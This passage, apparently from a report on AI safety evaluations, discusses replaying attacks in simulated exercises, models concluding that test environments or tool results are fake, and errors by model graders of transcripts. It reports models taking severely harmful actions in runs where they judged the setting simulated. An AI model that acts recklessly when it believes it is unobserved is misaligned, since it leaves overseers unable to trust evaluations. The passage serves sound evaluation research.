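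Starting from the middle of an attack also makes misbehavior more likely, because the model tends to continue what it was already doing. Starting from the beginning avoids this, but the model may recognize that the situation is simulated. In every run with severe harm in Anthropic's simulated exercise, the model concluded that the environment or the people in it were fake, and this time it was right. Recklessness in a simulation is still a bad sign in a model that can't reliably tell when it is in one, but it is weaker evidence about what the model would do to a real person. For the same reason, Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results. In 89% of runs in their broader exercise, it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

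Nobody can check every transcript by hand, so models grade them, and these graders make errors. Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage. If a grader misses a fifth of harmful actions in every condition, a true rate of 50% appears as 40% both before and after an edit that doesn't affect the model's behavior. But an edit could also change the grader's error rate. For example, adding signs that a system is real could make the grader more likely to call the same action harmful, so the model's behavior would seem to have changed when only the grader's had.
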